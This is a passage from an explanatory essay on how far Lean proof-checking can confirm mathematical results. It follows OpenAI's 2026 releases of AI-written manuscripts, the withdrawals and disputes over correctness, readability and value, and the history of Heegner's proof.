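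Before Lean can check an argument, someone has to translate it. Lean would have rejected Heegner's paper in its original form, because the paper only hinted at parts of its proof. A translator would have had to learn Weber's theory and fill the gaps, as Birch did, and would have done this only after deciding that the paper was worth the effort. Translating Corollary 3.12 is hard for a similar reason. Its critics don't believe it has an argument to translate, so its supporters will probably have to write the translation.

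Authors can leave a step unproven by writing "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry". This helps rule out missing steps, but an author can also add an assumption as a new axiom, so a reader should also use Lean to list the axioms behind each theorem.

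The formal statement may also differ from the intended one. For example, Lean will certify that 100 / 6 = 16 for natural numbers, because division then drops the remainder, but a reader who assumes ordinary division will think the claim is false. In advanced mathematics, a definition may run to hundreds of lines, and a small mistake in it can make the theorem easier to prove than the intended one. Someone who understands the subject has to compare the formal statement with the original question, though this usually takes far less time than checking the whole proof.

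Even if the formal theorem is the right one, the accompanying paper may contain a different proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs. If so, the kernel has checked only the Lean proof, and mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to check the written proof themselves.

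A later dispute was about what OpenAI's model had proved. In October the company said the model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. In the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the published assessments mainly check whether the Lean code matches the claims made in words. He disputes the promoters' suggestion that the result is half of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory. Woit is a harsh critic of the release, and others may disagree with him, but Lean can't settle which theorem would answer the physicists' question.

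Most reasoning outside mathematics can't be formalised in a useful way. To write Larry's argument about heaven in Lean, someone would first have to decide what Larry meant, including whether to add the two premises that Labov supplied. Lean also can't check whether people have different pictures of God, or how strongly one story about a carpenter supports travelling without a guide. Essay markers have to make these kinds of judgements all the time.

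### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant enough. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service.

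OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data, not finished papers, and warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative who gave a slightly different figure, saying that about half of the results were released without full verification.

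Earlier, in February, OpenAI had published informal proof attempts for ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, expert feedback suggested that at least five of the attempts were probably right, but experts judged one that OpenAI had been confident in to be incorrect.

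### Correctness

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours of the October release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One paper had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on that paper. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

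The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three out of 722) is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody had checked most of the unformalised papers. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the papers without a Lean proof.

Experts could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the unformalised papers. If they read 50 and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, or about two dozen bad papers if roughly 420 of the manuscripts lack a formal proof. A larger sample would narrow the range, but referees might need weeks for each paper.

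Asking a language model to check a proof is quicker and less reliable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University says she asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the best-known results a serious hallucination. She does not say whether an expert confirmed this. ChatGPT may have found a real error, or it may have rejected a sound proof because the claim was so surprising. No one could tell which unless it named the supposedly faulty step.

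### Readability

Some mathematicians found the papers nearly impossible to read. Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Researchers quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* found explanations that made no sense. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said the papers he had looked at did a better job of citing other authors.

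These are the impressions of a few people who looked at different papers, and nobody has rated a representative sample. But an editor who deleted every strange manuscript unread would also have deleted Heegner's. If an editor has a Lean proof and checks that its formal statement matches the claim, bad prose gives little reason to doubt the result.

Bad prose is still a good reason to ask for a rewrite, because checking a proof with Lean's kernel doesn't show why the theorem is true. A Lean proof may consist of thousands of small steps, each obviously correct, without showing which ideas matter. OpenAI has promised better explanations and citations in future releases.

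### Value

Some mathematicians thought the results extraordinary. One manuscript claims a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero. These are closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2, and the manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier work had not ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying the proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. His remark is about the theorem's importance and would no longer apply if the proof turned out to be wrong.

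The Japanese physicist Hal Tasaki has worked since the 1980s on the Haldane conjecture, which two of the manuscripts claim to solve. He told Toyo Keizai, in *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, that the release symbolised a historic turning point for mathematics and neighbouring fields. Michael Douglas of Harvard University called it the start of a new era.

Other results seem to matter less. Researchers found that people had already proved some of them. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had come up with them itself. The company did not respond to the magazine on this point. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would show how selective the collection is.

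Much of the criticism concerns OpenAI's conduct rather than the worth of the theorems. In September, 25 Fields medallists signed a statement that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat its open problems as benchmarks. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics said that publishing more than 700 files at once was a show of power, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Someone could agree with both complaints and still think the Riemann result is a great theorem.

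It may take years to find out which of the results lead to further discoveries. Birch was satisfied by the end of 1967 that Heegner's proof was right, but says it took him until perhaps 1973 to understand it properly. He lectured on the method in five countries and got little response. In 1982 Dick Gross wrote to him with a new way to study what mathematicians now call Heegner points, and by December Gross and Don Zagier had proved the theorem that made them famous.
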